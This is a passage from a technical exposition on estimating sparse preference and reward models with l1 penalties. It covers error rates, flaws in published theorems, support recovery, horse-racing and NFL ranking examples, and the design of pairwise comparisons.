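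Coordinate descent applies the same thresholding to one weight at a time, using the latest values of the others. Liu and colleagues use FISTA, an accelerated proximal method, for the feature weights in their horse-racing model. They alternate it with an update for the horses' abilities, which they leave unpenalised.

The analyst still has to choose β, and then decide whether to refit the selected features without a penalty to undo the shrinkage. Both choices depend on how much noise there is in the slopes, which the theory describes.

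### The slow rate and the fast rate

Yao and colleagues prove two guarantees for the l1 estimator. Both start from the fact that the estimate θ̂ has a penalised loss no higher than that of the true θ. Combining this with the curvature inequality used for the best k-feature fit gives

(γ/σ²) eᵀGe ≤ β‖θ‖₁ − β‖θ̂‖₁ + M‖e‖₁

where e = θ̂ − θ and M is the largest entry, in absolute value, of the slope of Q at θ. This M measures how strongly chance makes some feature look useful. The l1 estimate may use any number of features, so the proof can't project the noise onto a 2k-dimensional subspace as before. Instead it bounds each of the d entries of the slope, and a union bound over both signs produces a factor log(2d). With probability at least 1 − δ,

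M ≤ (√2 ωH/σ) × √((log 2d + log(1/δ))/n)

where H is the largest root mean square of any feature's differences.

The slow rate (Theorem 3.3) follows from setting β equal to this bound. Since ‖e‖₁ is at most ‖θ‖₁ + ‖θ̂‖₁, the terms in θ̂ cancel and the right-hand side is at most 2β‖θ‖₁. If θ is k-sparse and ‖θ‖₂ ≤ B, then ‖θ‖₁ ≤ B√k, so the prediction error is of order √(k log d/n). This result requires the curvature assumption but no condition on the Gram matrix, so it holds even if two features are identical. However, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

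The fast rate (Theorem 3.4) comes from doubling the penalty, so that β ≥ 2M. Half of it then offsets the noise, and the other half limits the errors outside the support. If e_S holds the errors on the support and e_R the rest, the inequality rearranges to

‖e_R‖₁ ≤ 3‖e_S‖₁

At least a quarter of the total absolute error therefore falls on the k features that matter. The restricted eigenvalue condition requires eᵀGe to be at least half of eᵀe for every vector of this kind, whichever k features form the support. In other words, no nearly sparse change in the weights may leave the predicted gaps almost unchanged. Under this condition ‖e_S‖₁ ≤ √(2k · eᵀGe), and

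(γ/σ²) eᵀGe ≤ 2β‖e_S‖₁ ≤ 2β√(2k · eᵀGe)

The slow-rate proof ends with a constant on the right, whereas here the right-hand side shrinks along with the error. Dividing by √(eᵀGe) and squaring gives a prediction error of at most 8σ⁴β²k/γ². With the penalty in the theorem, this is

eᵀGe ≤ 128 (ω²σ²/γ²) × k(log 2d + log(1/δ))/n

so the rate is k log d/n. The parameter error is at most twice as large.

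The printed theorem differs from its proof in two places. It multiplies only log 2d by k, whereas the proof multiplies both logarithms. More seriously, the proof assumes incoherence, a stronger condition that requires every entry of the Gram matrix to be within 1/(32k) of the matching entry of the identity matrix. For k = 100, no two features could then have a correlation much above 1/3,200. Even independent features have chance correlations of about 1/√n with n comparisons, so typical correlations become this small only at around ten million comparisons. The proof uses incoherence only to guarantee the restricted eigenvalue condition and to keep every feature's mean square below 2. Assuming these two conditions directly makes the theorem apply far more widely.

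### What the bounds say about the saving

Ignoring constants, the fast rate improves on the dense rate of d/n as long as k log(2d) is below d. For d = 2,048, log(2d) is 8.32, so the two rates are equal at k ≈ 246, or 12 per cent of the features. When all features are equally large and their differences have length at most L, H = L/√d and the slow rate becomes BL√(k log(2d)/d)/√n. This is smaller than the dense guarantee of BL/√n from the previous section only under the same condition on k.

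Even beyond 246 features, a well-chosen l1 penalty cannot do worse than the dense estimator, because setting β = 0 gives the dense estimator. The 246-feature threshold is only where this particular proof stops guaranteeing an advantage, and including the constants makes the threshold much lower. In the units of the previous section's table of guarantees, the dense guarantee is 2,211 and the l1 guarantee is 1,448 times k, so the l1 guarantee is better only for k = 1. Tightening every step of the proof for standardised, uncorrelated features raises this limit to about k = 10.

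A direct calculation for an easy case is more informative. Suppose the features are standardised and uncorrelated, choices are close to even, and n is much larger than d. Each unpenalised weight estimate then has independent, roughly normal noise with variance 4/n, and the l1 penalty soft-thresholds these estimates. If the threshold is τ noise standard deviations, then in units of 4/n, a relevant feature adds at most 1 + τ² to the error and an irrelevant feature adds 2[(1 + τ²)Φ(−τ) − τφ(τ)], where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. Choosing the best τ for each k gives the following worst-case errors.

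| k | Best τ | Error in units of 4/n | Saving over dense | Comparisons for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.95 | 123 | 17 | 49,000 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 411 | 5.0 | 164,000 |
| 246 | 1.1 | 760 | 2.7 | 304,000 |
| 500 | 0.8 | 1,178 | 1.7 | 471,000 |
| dense | 0 | 2,048 | 1 | 820,000 |

At k = 246, where comparing the rates shows no gain, the penalty still cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 2.7. The sparse errors in the third column are within 10 per cent of k log(d/k) + k. So in favourable conditions a fast algorithm achieves the theoretical saving. At k = 100, not knowing the right features in advance multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about four.

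### Two assumptions that conflict

The restricted eigenvalue condition also applies to vectors with a single nonzero entry. For these it requires every feature difference to have a mean square of at least 1/2. Adding this up over all features, the average squared length of the vector of feature differences must be at least d/2. But no such vector is longer than L, so

L ≥ √(d/2)

For the reward model, L has to be at least 32. Yao and colleagues use L = 1 for their constants, but at that value the restricted eigenvalue condition can hold for at most two features.

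The conflict matters because the curvature constant γ falls roughly like e^(−BL)/2 in the Bradley-Terry model with σ = 1. At BL = 32, γ is about 6 × 10^(−15), and the factor 1/γ² in the fast rate is about 2.5 × 10^28. For k = 100, the theorem then guarantees an error below 1 only after more than 10^33 comparisons. More generally, 1/γ² grows at least as fast as e^(B√(2d)), much faster than the logarithmic growth in d that the theorem is meant to establish.

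Shrinking B to 1/32 keeps BL at 1 and γ at 0.098, but makes the preferences very weak. If the features are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1/2, setting all weights to zero gives a prediction error of at most 1/2,048. For k = 100, the guaranteed error bound falls below that only with more than 16 billion comparisons.

The fast rate still holds, because the problem comes from using BL to bound the gaps. One fix is to bound them directly. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1 and the slope of the logistic curve stays above 1/(2e), or 0.18, whatever d is. (The printed lemma later multiplies squared errors by 2e where the factor should be (2e)², which changes only the constant.) An l1 estimator can impose the same limit by considering only weights whose predicted gaps on the collected pairs lie between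 -1 and 1. These constraints are linear, so the problem remains convex. The assumption is a real restriction, though, because it caps every choice probability at 0.73.

Another approach needs the curvature only near the true parameter. When a gap changes by s, the slope of the logistic curve falls by at most a factor of e^|s|. If the estimated gaps are within 1 of the true ones, the curvature is therefore at least 37 per cent of its value at the true parameter. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) uses this property to show that, above a sample size that depends on which pairs were compared, the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate is finite and unique with high probability, even without a cap on the length of θ. These results cover dense parameters, and nobody appears to have extended the argument to fixed comparisons with an l1 penalty.

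For random features and a sparse θ, such an argument exists. Negahban, Ravikumar and colleagues (2010), in *A Unified Framework for High-Dimensional Analysis of M-Estimators with Decomposable Regularizers*, replace the global curvature assumption with restricted strong convexity. In many models, for every change Δ in the weights with length at most 1, the loss rises above its tangent at θ by at least

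c₁|Δ|² − c₂ (log d/n) ‖Δ‖₁²

with high probability. The errors of the l1 estimate satisfy ‖Δ‖₁ ≤ 4√k|Δ|, by the same argument as in the fast-rate proof. So the subtracted term is at most 16c₂(k log d/n)|Δ|², and it uses up no more than half of the curvature once n exceeds 32(c₂/c₁) k log d. The parameter error is then at most 36kβ²/c₁².

In this argument, c₁ and c₂ depend on typical gaps instead of the largest possible gap. With standardised, uncorrelated Gaussian features and a θ of length 1, the logistic curve's average slope over all pairs is 0.21 for any d, close to its maximum of 0.25. This explains why the easy case in the table behaves well although its L is about 45. A language model's features are neither Gaussian nor uncorrelated, so for the reward model we still have to assume that the data meet the condition.

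### The synthetic experiments

Yao and colleagues test the l1 estimator on artificial preferences with d = 100. They draw a θ with k nonzero weights at random positions and rescale it to length 1. The features of each option are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the Bradley-Terry model generates the choices. Over 20 repetitions, they compare the prediction error of the l1 estimate with that of unpenalized maximum likelihood.

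The l1 estimate does better as k/d falls, and its advantage is largest when n is small. The larger advantage at small n would on its own be weak evidence that sparsity matters, because almost any form of shrinkage helps when data are scarce, and the experiment didn't compare against a ridge penalty. The improvement as k/d falls is more convincing. Since θ always has length 1 and the features are independent, a ridge penalty should help about equally at every k, so an advantage that grows with sparsity must come mostly from the zeros in θ.

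These data don't satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 3.4 as printed, because the difference between two uniform features has a mean square of 1/6 and the theorem requires at least 1/2. Rescaling the features would fix this without changing the choices, so the experiment still fairly illustrates the repaired theory.

In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues search for the best penalty β. They set d = 100 and σ = 0.1, so that the better option wins about 87 per cent of the time, and vary n from 10 to 100,000, again with 20 repetitions. They smooth the errors with cubic polynomials and plot them against n and β on logarithmic scales. The lowest errors lie along a line with slope −1/2, as both theorems predict, so the best penalty is a tenth as large with 100 times as many comparisons.

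The search supports the exponent in the theorems but not the constant. It used the true prediction error, which is known only in a simulation, and its results helped set the penalties in the first experiment. The l1 estimate was therefore tuned better than a developer could tune it with real data.

### Choosing the penalty in practice

When features are standardised and choices are nearly even, the chance component of each slope has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which we can use as a common unit for penalties. In the easy case with k = 100, the best penalty is 0.7/√n, or 1.4 standard deviations. With the printed ω and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the penalty in Theorem 3.4 is 9.8/√n, or about 20 standard deviations.

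A penalty that large would ruin the fit. If θ has 100 equal weights of 0.1, it sets almost all of them to zero until n reaches roughly 200,000. If the weights are large enough to stay nonzero, the shrinkage makes the prediction error 19 times that of the fit with no penalty. The theorem's β is so large because it has to exceed twice the largest chance slope among all 2,048 features, and every intermediate bound is rounded up. Accurate prediction doesn't require a β this large, since including some irrelevant features with small weights adds less error than shrinking the weight of every relevant one.

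For the last layer of the Llama model, Yao and colleagues set β to 0.5/√n, or 0.018 at n = 800, without tuning it. On standardised features, this value would equal one standard deviation of the noise, and in the easy case it would still reduce the error by a factor of 4.1 at k = 100.

Cross-validation avoids guessing the constant. The analyst divides the comparisons into five or ten parts, holds out each part in turn, and fits the model to the rest for a range of penalties, starting from the largest useful value. The analyst then chooses the penalty that gives the held-out choices the highest likelihood, averaged over the parts. Comparisons that share a prompt should stay in the same part, because otherwise the held-out choices are too easy to predict. The final accuracy has to be measured on data that weren't used to choose β. When Yao and colleagues fine-tune whole networks, they try 13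 penalties and report the test accuracy of the best, which makes the l1 method look somewhat better than it is.

The penalty that predicts best is too small to identify the relevant features. At a penalty of 1.4 standard deviations, about 16 per cent of irrelevant features pass by chance, so the fit keeps roughly 315 of them alongside the 100 that matter. Refitting without a penalty then restores the full noise in all 315 irrelevant weights, which raises the error from 411 to 1,231 units in the easy case.

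Refitting works better after a stricter selection. With a threshold of three standard deviations, only about five irrelevant features pass. The error after refitting is 157 units if all the relevant weights are large, but about 560 if they all lie near the threshold, because selection then drops many of them. An analyst who plans to refit should therefore choose β by cross-validating selection and refitting together, rather than the penalised fit alone.

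### Other estimators

Iterative hard thresholding is one of several alternatives that avoid the shrinkage. It takes the same downhill step, then keeps the k largest weights in absolute value unchanged and sets the rest to zero. In the phone example with k = 3, the first step would give (−0.80, 0.72, 0.40, 0) instead of (−0.60, 0.52, 0.20, 0). The analyst has to choose k, and an early mistake about which weights are nonzero can persist when features are correlated.

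Non-convex penalties, such as SCAD and MCP, resemble the l1 penalty near zero but become constant for large weights, so they don't shrink those weights. The objective may have several local minima, however, so the result can depend on where the algorithm starts. Starting from the l1 solution is a common precaution.

A spike-and-slab prior assumes that each weight is exactly zero with some probability (the spike) and otherwise comes from a broad distribution (the slab). Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each feature matters, which is more informative than a single list of selected features. The exact calculation involves all 2^2048 possible sets of nonzero weights, so analysts sample from these sets or use approximations.

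The sorted l1 penalty addresses the gap between log d and log(d/k). It penalizes the largest weight at the highest rate, the second largest at a slightly lower rate, and so on. The rate for the j-th largest weight is proportional to √(log(2d/j)), which reflects how large the j-th strongest chance effect is likely to be. Yao and colleagues credit Bellec, Lecué and Tsybakov (2018) with proving that a polynomial-time method can reach the minimax rate. For k = 100, going from k log(2d) to k log(d/k) reduces the bound by a factor of 2.8. Like the fast rate for the ordinary l1 penalty, this result requires that the features not be too strongly correlated.

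### Correlated features and the limits of fast algorithms

The best k-feature fit doesn't need a restricted eigenvalue condition to predict well. If two features are identical, for example, it can use either one and make the same predictions. One might hope that a better proof would remove the condition for the l1 estimator too, or that another fast algorithm would not need it.

Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan (2014), in *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression*, give strong evidence against this. They study numerical measurements with Gaussian noise. Let κ be the restricted eigenvalue constant, which replaces 1/2 in the condition above. The best k-feature fit has a prediction error of order σ²k log d/n on any design. The guarantee for a lasso fit cut down to its k largest weights is worse by a factor of 1/κ². With κ = 0.01, the lasso fit needs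 10,000 times as many measurements for the same guarantee.

Their theorem says that this factor is unavoidable for some designs. It assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, a slightly stronger form of the widely believed conjecture that P and NP differ. Under this assumption there are designs, with κ below about 0.03, on which every polynomial-time estimator that returns a k-sparse vector has a worst-case error of at least a constant times

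(1/κ²) × σ²k^(1−δ) log d/n

where δ can be as small as one likes. Knowing the design in advance doesn't help, because the theorem fixes it before the algorithm is chosen.

Fitting the model from comparisons should be at least as hard as fitting it from measurements, because keeping only the signs of noisy measurements of θ · z turns them into comparisons from Thurstone's model. An algorithm that reached the fast rate from comparisons on every design would therefore also reach it from measurements. That would contradict the theorem, provided the parameters that make the problem hard keep the utility gaps within the range where the comparison guarantee applies.

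The result concerns the worst design, so it doesn't show that the features of any actual language model are hard. It also doesn't rule out that an estimator could do better by returning more than k nonzero weights, as the ordinary l1 estimate often does. For the lasso, Zhang and colleagues cite a construction by Foygel and Srebro with only two relevant features, in which the prediction error falls no faster than 1/√n.

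The slow rate holds for every Gram matrix, so a developer whose features are strongly correlated can still count on an error that shrinks like 1/√n, but might not get the faster decline. Merging near-duplicate features before fitting makes the faster decline more likely. Rotating the features until they are uncorrelated would satisfy the restricted eigenvalue condition but, as in the flawed proof of the lower bound, would generally destroy the sparsity.

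## Finding out which features matter

A penalty tuned for prediction leaves some irrelevant features in the model, and these mislead a developer who wants to know what annotators reward. To find out, the developer must recover the support of θ, which requires stronger assumptions than accurate prediction does.

A model can predict preferences well even if it gives weight to the wrong feature. Suppose response length and the number of bullet points, both standardised, have a correlation of 0.95 across the collected pairs, and annotators give length a weight of 0.5 and ignore bullet points. A model with a weight of 0.475 on bullet points and zero on length then has a prediction error of 0.024, compared with 0.25 for a model with no features. The bullet-point model's choice probabilities are typically off by about four percentage points.

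### Weights too small to find

In the easy case of standardised, uncorrelated features, the noise in each weight estimate has a standard deviation of 2/√n. With k = 100, excluding all 1,948 irrelevant features with 95 per cent probability requires a threshold of 4.2 standard deviations. For the estimates of all 100 relevant features to exceed this threshold with the same probability, the smallest true weight must be another 3.3 standard deviations higher, at about 15/√n. Theorists call such a requirement a minimum-signal condition.

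If all 100 weights equal 0.1, about 22,000 comparisons are enough to identify exactly which features matter. If one weight is 0.01 instead, this takes more than a million comparisons, although leaving that feature out would add only 0.0001 to the prediction error. The number of comparisons needed therefore depends on the smallest weight, which nobody knows in advance.

### Irrelevant features that stand in for relevant ones

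Correlation causes a different problem by making irrelevant features more likely to enter the fit. At the l1 solution, the slope of Q for each relevant feature still has size β, because the shrinkage leaves part of the feature's effect unexplained. An irrelevant feature that is correlated with a relevant one has some of this slope too. In the example, the slope for bullet points is 0.95β plus noise, so they stay out of the fit only if the noise is below 0.05β.

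The penalty must therefore be larger than for uncorrelated features, so a weight must also be larger to stay nonzero. When the correlation is ρ, the relevant noise is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²) and the margin falls from 1 to 1 − ρ. The required number of comparisons grows by the square of the ratio of these two factors. That square equals (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 39 when ρ = 0.95.

Sometimes collecting more comparisons cannot remove an irrelevant feature from the fit. Suppose annotators reward only length and headings, each with weight β. These two features are uncorrelated, but bullet points have a correlation of 0.6 with each. Even without noise, the slope for bullet points is 0.6β + 0.6β = 1.2β. This exceeds β, so bullet points enter the fit however many comparisons there are.

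The incoherence condition rules this out. *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (Wainwright, 2006) requires that regressing each irrelevant feature on the relevant ones give coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most 1 − ε, for some ε > 0. Yao and colleagues use the same name for a much stricter condition, which limits every entry of the Gram matrix.

Even independent features violate incoherence by chance when data are scarce. With n observations, each coefficient in these regressions has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so the sum of k of them, with signs, has a standard deviation of about √(k/n). The largest of d − k such sums is about √(2k log(d − k)/n), which is below 1 only if n exceeds 2k log(d − k). Wainwright proves a nearly identical threshold for numerical measurements with independent Gaussian features. In large problems, the lasso almost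 always recovers the support with more than 2k log(d − k) + k + 1 measurements, provided the smallest weight is large enough, and almost always fails with fewer. For the reward model with k = 100, the threshold is 1,616. An l1 fit to 800 comparisons, each less informative than a numerical measurement, is therefore unlikely to select the right features.

Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, extend the argument to yes-or-no outcomes. They identify which binary variables, such as politicians' votes, depend directly on one another by running an l1 logistic regression of each variable on all the others. They impose incoherence on the Fisher information, a version of the Gram matrix that gives less weight to observations whose outcome is nearly certain. Their guarantee needs on the order of k³ log d observations,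 or k² log d if the conditions hold for the collected data, while accurate prediction needs only about k log d.

The l1 penalty requires incoherence because it shrinks the weights of relevant features, which leaves slope for other features to pick up. The non-convex penalties described earlier avoid this by leaving large weights unshrunk, and *Support recovery without incoherence* (2014) argues for them on these grounds. Another option is to run the l1 fit and then delete small weights. *Thresholded Lasso for high dimensional variable selection and statistical estimation* (2010) analyses this approach under restricted eigenvalue conditions, but applies its last and strictest step only when the smallest relevant weight is large enough. Both approaches still need a minimum signal.

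### Items with scores of their own

So far, utility has depended only on features. In horse racing, it also depends on which horse is running. The model of Liu and colleagues gives horse j in a particular race the utility

u_j + x_j · θ

where u_j is the horse's own score and x_j holds its features in that race. The probability that a horse wins is proportional to the exponential of its utility. The same rule then determines the runner-up among the remaining horses, and so on down the field. With two horses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The Compar:IA regression has the same structure, with language models in place of horses.

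Liu and colleagues write n for the number of items and N for the number of comparisons. Here, m is the number of items and n is still the number of comparisons, and a whole race counts as one comparison.

When a model gives each item its own score, some feature weights become impossible to estimate. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) gives the example of features that never change for an item. A horse's own score, for instance, can completely absorb any effect of its country of birth. Features such as starting position or weight carried avoid this problem because they vary from race to race.

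Liu and colleagues give an exact condition for a unique answer when θ is k-sparse. The comparisons must connect all the items, directly or through other items. Also, once the analyst subtracts the part of each column of feature differences that the item scores could reproduce, every set of 2k resulting columns must be linearly independent, as in the model without item scores. If some set is dependent, one can split the dependency between two k-sparse vectors that give every race the same probabilities.

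The estimator applies the l1 penalty to the feature weights only. Its main assumption is a version of incoherence that applies after removing the influence of the item scores. With high probability, the estimate then includes no irrelevant features, and its error satisfies

|θ̂ − θ| ≤ C max{ √(k log(m + d)/n), √k · mD/n }

The first term is the usual l1 rate (squaring it gives k log(m + d)/n). The second comes from estimating m item scores from the same data. D measures how far errors in these scores can spread through the network of comparisons, and in well-mixed random networks it is at most of order log m. The second term falls faster as n grows, but with 300 items and 1,000 features, ignoring constants, it stays larger than the first until n reaches about 12,600 × D².

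Exact recovery also requires every nonzero weight to exceed a constant times the same bound. The error in one weight can't exceed the length of the whole error vector, so a weight above the bound can't be estimated as zero. This argument usually overestimates the error in each weight, because the total error is normally spread over k weights. The theorem also assumes that the sum of the absolute weights stays bounded as the problem grows. If k equal weights have a fixed total, each is of order 1/k, and the first term alone requires n to be of order k³ log(m + d), as in the result of Ravikumar and colleagues.

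### Simulated comparisons and real races

Liu and colleagues test the estimator on simulated pairwise comparisons with d = 1,000, running each setting 300 times. They use 100 to 500 items and about 4,900 to 60,000 comparisons. As the theory predicts, the error in θ grows roughly like √k once k reaches 6, and the error in the item scores hardly changes until k exceeds 10.

The support recovery experiments give k = 30 or 50 relevant features equal weights and vary the size of those weights from 0.025 to 0.4. The fit almost never includes an irrelevant feature, but it misses relevant ones when their weights are too small. As the weights grow, the probability of exact recovery jumps from near zero to near one. The jump comes at smaller weights when there are more items (and hence more comparisons), and at larger weights when k is larger.

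The penalties in these experiments show the conflict between prediction and selection. To measure estimation error, Liu and colleagues set the penalty to between 0.1 and 0.5 times √(log(m + d)/n), choosing the multiple that best predicts held-out comparisons. To study selection, they fix the multiple at 1, which makes the penalty almost four standard deviations of the noise when choices are nearly even. The simulated features are independent, so the experiments don't test what happens when incoherence fails.

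The real data cover 1,114 Hong Kong races with 1,796 horses between June 2015 and July 2017. The 2,879 candidate features include recent form, starting position, weight carried, jockey and trainer records, and pairwise interactions. Liu and colleagues fit three models to the first 885 races and predict the other 229.

| | Horse scores only | l1 penalty | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with nonzero weights | 0 | 103 | 2,852 |
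| Winner correct | 16.59% | 19.21% | 16.16% |
| First two correct, in order | 4.37% | 5.68% | 0.87% |
| First three correct, in order | 0.87% | 1.75% | 0.00% |
| Average negative log-likelihood, training races | not reported | 17.7 | 15.2 |
| Average negative log-likelihood, test races | not reported | 24.8 | 49.2 |

The unpenalised model with all features clearly overfits, since its likelihood is better on the training races but by far the worse on the test races. The advantage of the l1 fit over horse scores alone is much less certain, because the percentages correspond to 44 and 38 correctly predicted winners and each has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

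The 103 selected features are not necessarily the ones that matter. Liu and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, which favours prediction over selection. The interactions are correlated with the features they combine, so it is doubtful that the incoherence condition holds. The theorem also requires n to be much larger than D²mk, and the data don't meet this condition because there are fewer races than horses.

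Even the sign of a selected weight can be hard to interpret. The largest weight in the l1 fit is on the horse's average finishing position in past races, and it is positive (0.65), so a worse record raises the predicted utility. Without horse scores in the model, the weight is −0.32. Liu and colleagues explain that the horse score already measures ability, so the weight compares horses of equal estimated ability, and a poor record means a horse has performed below that ability. Reversing the signs of this weight and a similar one lowers the share of winners predicted correctly to 15.72 per cent. But the test leaves the other weights unchanged, and because all the weights were fitted together, changing any large one alone would probably lower accuracy.

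### Sparse item scores and tied items

The l1 penalty can also apply to the items' own scores instead of the feature weights. *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2024) assumes that a few features explain the utilities of most items and that only k items have a nonzero score of their own. For example, staffing and funding might explain the utilities of all but a few universities.

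This assumption lets us estimate the effects of features that never change for an item. If the items' feature vectors are in general position, any change in the weights of d features alters the utilities of at least m − d items relative to the rest. Two k-sparse sets of item scores differ for at most 2k items, so a change in the scores can't cancel a change in the weights if 2k + d + 1 ≤ m. Without sparsity, separating the item scores from the feature effects requires a convention, such as the orthogonality constraint used in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (2022).

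If each item takes part in about r comparisons, the error in any item score is at most of order √((d + 1) log m / r), with a further factor that grows with the spread of the utilities. Items whose own score is well above this level can be identified as exceptions. Fan and colleagues also give a test of whether the features explain everything, as the reward model in our example assumes. They remove the shrinkage from each estimated score, divide it by its standard error and compare the largest result with its simulated distribution under the hypothesis that all item scores are zero. However, with 5 features and 10 exceptional items among 1,000, the proof requires about 140,000 comparisons per item, ignoring constant factors.

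The ranking lasso of Masarotto and Varin (2012), in *The Ranking Lasso and Its Application to Sport Tournaments*, places the sparsity in the differences between item scores. It adds a penalty proportional to

Σ w_ij |u_i − u_j|, summed over all pairs of items

which sets many differences to exactly zero and so sorts the items into tied groups. The weights w_ij are the inverses of the differences in the unpenalised estimates, so that large differences shrink less. With equal weights, teams often landed in different groups from their closest neighbours in the ranking.

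For the 32 teams and 256 matches of the 2010–11 National Football League season, the method found nine groups of teams using AIC to choose the penalty and seven using BIC, another standard criterion. Masarotto and Varin then repeatedly fitted the model to a random half of the matches and predicted the rest. The average negative log-likelihood fell from 139.9 without a penalty to 119.1 with AIC and 117.2 with BIC. All the methods did better than a coin toss on about 60 per cent of matches, so the gain came mostly from less extreme probabilities. Refitting the groups without a penalty raised the averages to 135.2 and 131.6, so shrinkage accounts for much more of the improvement than grouping does.

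A developer has to choose between these models by which assumption is most plausible. Sparse feature weights suit races with thousands of recorded conditions, and sparse item scores suit items that a short description explains well. The ranking lasso uses no features of the items, so it can identify items that are nearly equal but can't show why one item beats another.

### Checking a selected set

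Stability selection tests whether the choice of features depends on the particular sample. The analyst repeats the l1 fit on many random halves of the data and keeps the features that appear in at least, say, 90 per cent of the fits. Meinshausen and Bühlmann, who introduced the method in 2010, showed that the expected number of irrelevant features kept is at most q²/((2π − 1)d), where q is the average number of features selected per fit and π is the cut-off. With d = 2,048 features, q = 50 and π = 0.9, the bound is about 1.5. It assumes that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful when only some of them resemble relevant ones.

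Near-duplicate features cause the opposite error. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) shows that the lasso tends to pick one feature from a highly correlated group, almost at random. If length appears in half of the fits and bullet points in the other half, both miss the cut-off, even though every fit includes one of them. The paper calls this "vote splitting" and counts votes for clusters of features instead. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) points out that clusters can mislead if the analyst groups the features wrongly, or if the relationships are more complex than pairwise correlation. It instead compares the subspaces that the selected features span, so a fit that picks bullet points still counts as support for length.

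Resampling can detect features that were selected by chance, but not features that are selected systematically. In the example with headings, bullet points would be selected in nearly every fit and so would look stable.

Knockoffs, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, provide a control group. The analyst generates a fake copy of every feature without looking at the choices. The copies must have the same correlations with one another, and with the other real features, as the originals do. The analyst then fits all 2d features together and subtracts the absolute weight of each copy from that of its original. For an irrelevant feature, the result W is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the large negative values indicate how many of the large positive ones are false. To keep the expected share of false selections below 10 per cent, the analyst finds the smallest cut-off t for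 which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

and keeps the features with W ≥ t. The method therefore selects at least ten features or none. For logistic regression, it requires a good model of how the features are distributed, which a developer can estimate from responses that nobody has compared. Near-duplicates remain difficult. A fake copy of length must be as strongly correlated with bullet points as length itself is, so it closely resembles the original and W tends to be small.

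Confidence intervals must also account for the selection. Among 2,048 irrelevant, uncorrelated features, the strongest typically has an estimate 3.6 standard deviations from zero, so an ordinary test would give it a p-value of about 0.0003. The simplest remedy is to select features on one half of the comparisons and compute ordinary intervals on the other half. These intervals are valid for the best weights within the selected set, but they don't show that the set is right. For example, if the set contains bullet points but omits length, the weight on bullet points will be significantly different from zero.

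Debiasing avoids splitting the data. Fan and colleagues correct each penalised item score with one step of Newton's method, which approximately removes the shrinkage and leaves an estimate with normally distributed error. Feature weights in a model with many item scores need a further correction. Yan finds that even unpenalised estimates of these weights are biased enough to affect confidence intervals when the number of items grows and each pair is compared only a few times. Liu and colleagues leave inference for their model to future work, so they give no confidence intervals for the 103 racing features.

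## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The results so far assume the pairs are given. In practice, a developer can generate far more responses than annotators have time to compare, and choosing which pairs to compare gives the developer some control over the Gram matrix.

### What a set of pairs can reveal

A comparison gives no information about the weight of a feature that is the same in both options. If the phone with the better camera always has an interface that is better by the same amount, as in the shop described earlier, the answers can determine only the sum of the two weights.

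Suppose an analyst can collect n = 400 comparisons of phones that differ by at most one point in camera quality and one point in interface quality. When choices are close to even, the variance of each estimated weight is 4/n times the matching diagonal entry of the inverse Gram matrix.

| Pairs shown | Average product of the two differences | Standard error, camera | Standard error, interface |
|---|---|---|---|
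| 200 where one phone is better on both, 200 where each is better on one | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 380 and 20 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 400 and 0 | 1 | undetermined | undetermined |
| 400 that differ only in the camera | 0 | 0.10 | undetermined |

The 380-20 design would need about 2,100 comparisons to match the balanced one. But both designs have an expected prediction error of 0.02 on their own pairs, so an analyst who checks only how well the model predicts similar pairs would not notice the difference.

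### Planning the pairs

In the Bradley-Terry model with σ = 1, a comparison with feature difference z and choice probability p adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the Fisher information, whose inverse approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. A larger feature difference increases zzᵀ but tends to make the choice more predictable, which reduces p(1 − p). The smartphone buyer's weight on price is −0.5 per hundred euros. For two phones that differ only in price, the most informative difference is about 480 euros, at which the buyer chooses the cheaper phone 92 per cent of the time. This comparison gives 7.5 times as much information about the price weight as one with a difference of 100 euros.

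The analyst must already know the weight to calculate the 480 euros, so early answers help in choosing later pairs even when θ is not sparse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the choice of comparisons as a sequential design problem. The choice of annotator matters too. In one model the review describes, each annotator has a consistency parameter that multiplies the utility gap. For choices that are close to even, the information grows with the square of this parameter, so an annotator who is twice as consistent as the others provides as much information as four of them.

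A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, and an A-optimal design minimises the trace of its inverse, which is the expected parameter error. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses optimal design to select batches of pairs greedily, so that annotators can work in parallel. Its guarantee places θ inside an ellipsoid that is narrow in the directions the chosen pairs cover well and wide in the others. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a design whose guaranteed number of comparisons depends on the difficulty of the particular problem, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case.

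These methods are harder to justify when training adjusts a whole network, because they then rely on local approximations to the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that nobody has fully studied how good those approximations are. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) make the calculation manageable by tracking uncertainty only within a low-dimensional subspace of the network's parameters. They update their estimate after each answer with an extended Kalman filter. Using a subspace isn't a sparsity assumption, since moving along one direction of it can change every weight.

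Standard design criteria don't use sparsity either. For the reward model, they spread the comparisons over all 2,048 features, although 1,948 of them may be irrelevant.

### Adapting to earlier answers

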